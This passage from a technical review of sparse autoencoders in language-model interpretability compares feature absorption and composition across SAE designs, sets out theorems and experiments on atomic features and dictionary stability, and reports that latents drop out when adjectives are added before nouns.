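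Within each pair of designs, a lower composition rate does not mean less absorption. OrtSAE and Matryoshka have nearly equal composition rates in Gemma, with OrtSAE slightly lower, but OrtSAE's absorption rate is more than six times as high. In Llama, it is about three times as high. The mismatch is clearer in the older designs. The ReLU SAE for Llama has a lower composition rate than the BatchTopK SAE, which should mean more atomic latents, but it has more than three times as much absorption of first-letter features.

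The first-letter test is narrow and favours Matryoshka SAEs, because letters are common enough to get latents in the smaller nested dictionaries. Absorption also concerns features that imply one another, whereas colour and shape are independent. A Matryoshka SAE could therefore have little absorption and still merge independent features. Showing this would require a recall test with labelled pairs of independent properties, such as a text's language and subject.

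### Do atomic features exist?

This discussion assumes that a language model has atomic features. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a unique, complete set of atomic features exists. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* and the longer *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assume that such a set exists and work out what should follow.

The theorem assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ atomic directions out of $M$. If the data are varied enough, no other dictionary can reconstruct them exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. The coloured shapes, for which the composite dictionary needs fewer active latents than the atomic one, are not a counterexample because they do not meet the condition about varied data. That condition requires the strengths of colour and shape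 to vary separately, whereas the example fixes them at the same value. It also requires every combination of atoms to occur, including red with blue. The theorem therefore does not cover features with steady strengths and restricted combinations, which are the conditions that most favour composition.

A second theorem concerns SAEs too small to hold every atom. If $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ is present, and the atoms are numbered from the most to the least common, a good dictionary of $m$ latents recovers every atom for which

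$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. Larger SAEs should thus keep the common atoms they already have and add rarer ones. The guarantee is loose. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, although simulations recovered many more.

The experiments used nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072, and two embedding models, Google's and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by their activations instead gave figures of 60% and 66%. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions had a match, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity.

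These results count against a general loss of broad features in large dictionaries. The matches by activation are more relevant, since they show that many latents also keep firing on much the same texts. But a recurring latent is not necessarily atomic, because training on similar text can lead both SAEs to merge the same features if they often occur together. At a threshold of 0.7, an equal blend of two perpendicular features also counts as a match for either of them. And the vectors describe whole texts, so the results may not apply to activations for single tokens, where concept-plus-token latents arise. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the crowding of a latent by its neighbours is a better predictor of whether it recurs across random starting points than any of five other statistics available from a single training run. Decoder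 geometry therefore gives some indication of which latents to trust.

Results for the letter "a" support the theory. Its latent lost recall in the medium-sized dictionaries but matched the letter better again in the largest ones. The larger dictionaries also had more active latents, 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They attribute much of the splitting to too strict a limit on active latents. If so, a composite in a dictionary with a low L0 may result more from that limit than from an inability to find the feature.

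Hu and colleagues define atoms differently, by how well they reconstruct activations and how reliably one can tell their combinations apart. Their stability score is the largest quantile at which $\mu < 1/(2K-1)$ holds. This is Miller and colleagues' inequality rearranged, but with a similarity measure that takes account of the activations. Hu and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents can fire past a positive or a negative threshold. These SAEs scored above 98 out of 100 for stability in all eight combinations of model and data set, while a public Gemma 2 2B SAE scored about 67 on Wikipedia text. Across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE design, more stable dictionaries tended to have more monosemantic latents, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

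A high stability score alone doesn't exclude composites. With one active latent, the inequality requires only that no two directions coincide, so the coloured shapes would satisfy it. A comparison with HowNet is more informative. HowNet is a database in which experts describe concepts using small units of meaning called sememes. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six. If the atoms are the model's basic units, a property that seems simple to us, such as "German", may be a combination in the model. A dictionary without a latent for it would then have lost a useful concept but not an atomic feature.

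### Latents that disappear when a phrase gets longer

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests recall without deciding in advance which features are atomic. If latents stand for separate properties, describing a shovel as yellow should add latents for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" active. The researchers put up to five compatible adjectives before each of 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

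Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. In the researchers' toy model, by contrast, two features presented together to wide SAEs activated nearly the same latents as they did when presented separately.

A latent can disappear without the feature being lost. In the middle layers, about 60% of the latents that disappeared after one adjective would have been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used the property. Most previously active latents that disappeared had inputs close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative inputs, so the adjective seldom suppressed them strongly. Some may have been near their thresholds to begin with.

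Composites such as "yellow shovel" could account for part of the loss, but probably not most of it. Matryoshka SAEs, which have low composition and absorption rates in other models, showed broadly the same pattern as other designs. The experiment did not measure composition rates, so it can't show whether SAEs with lower rates lose fewer latents. A linear classifier trained to detect "shovel" would help explain the losses. If it still detected "shovel" in "yellow shovel" after the relevant latent had stopped activating, the SAE would have lost a feature that the model had kept.
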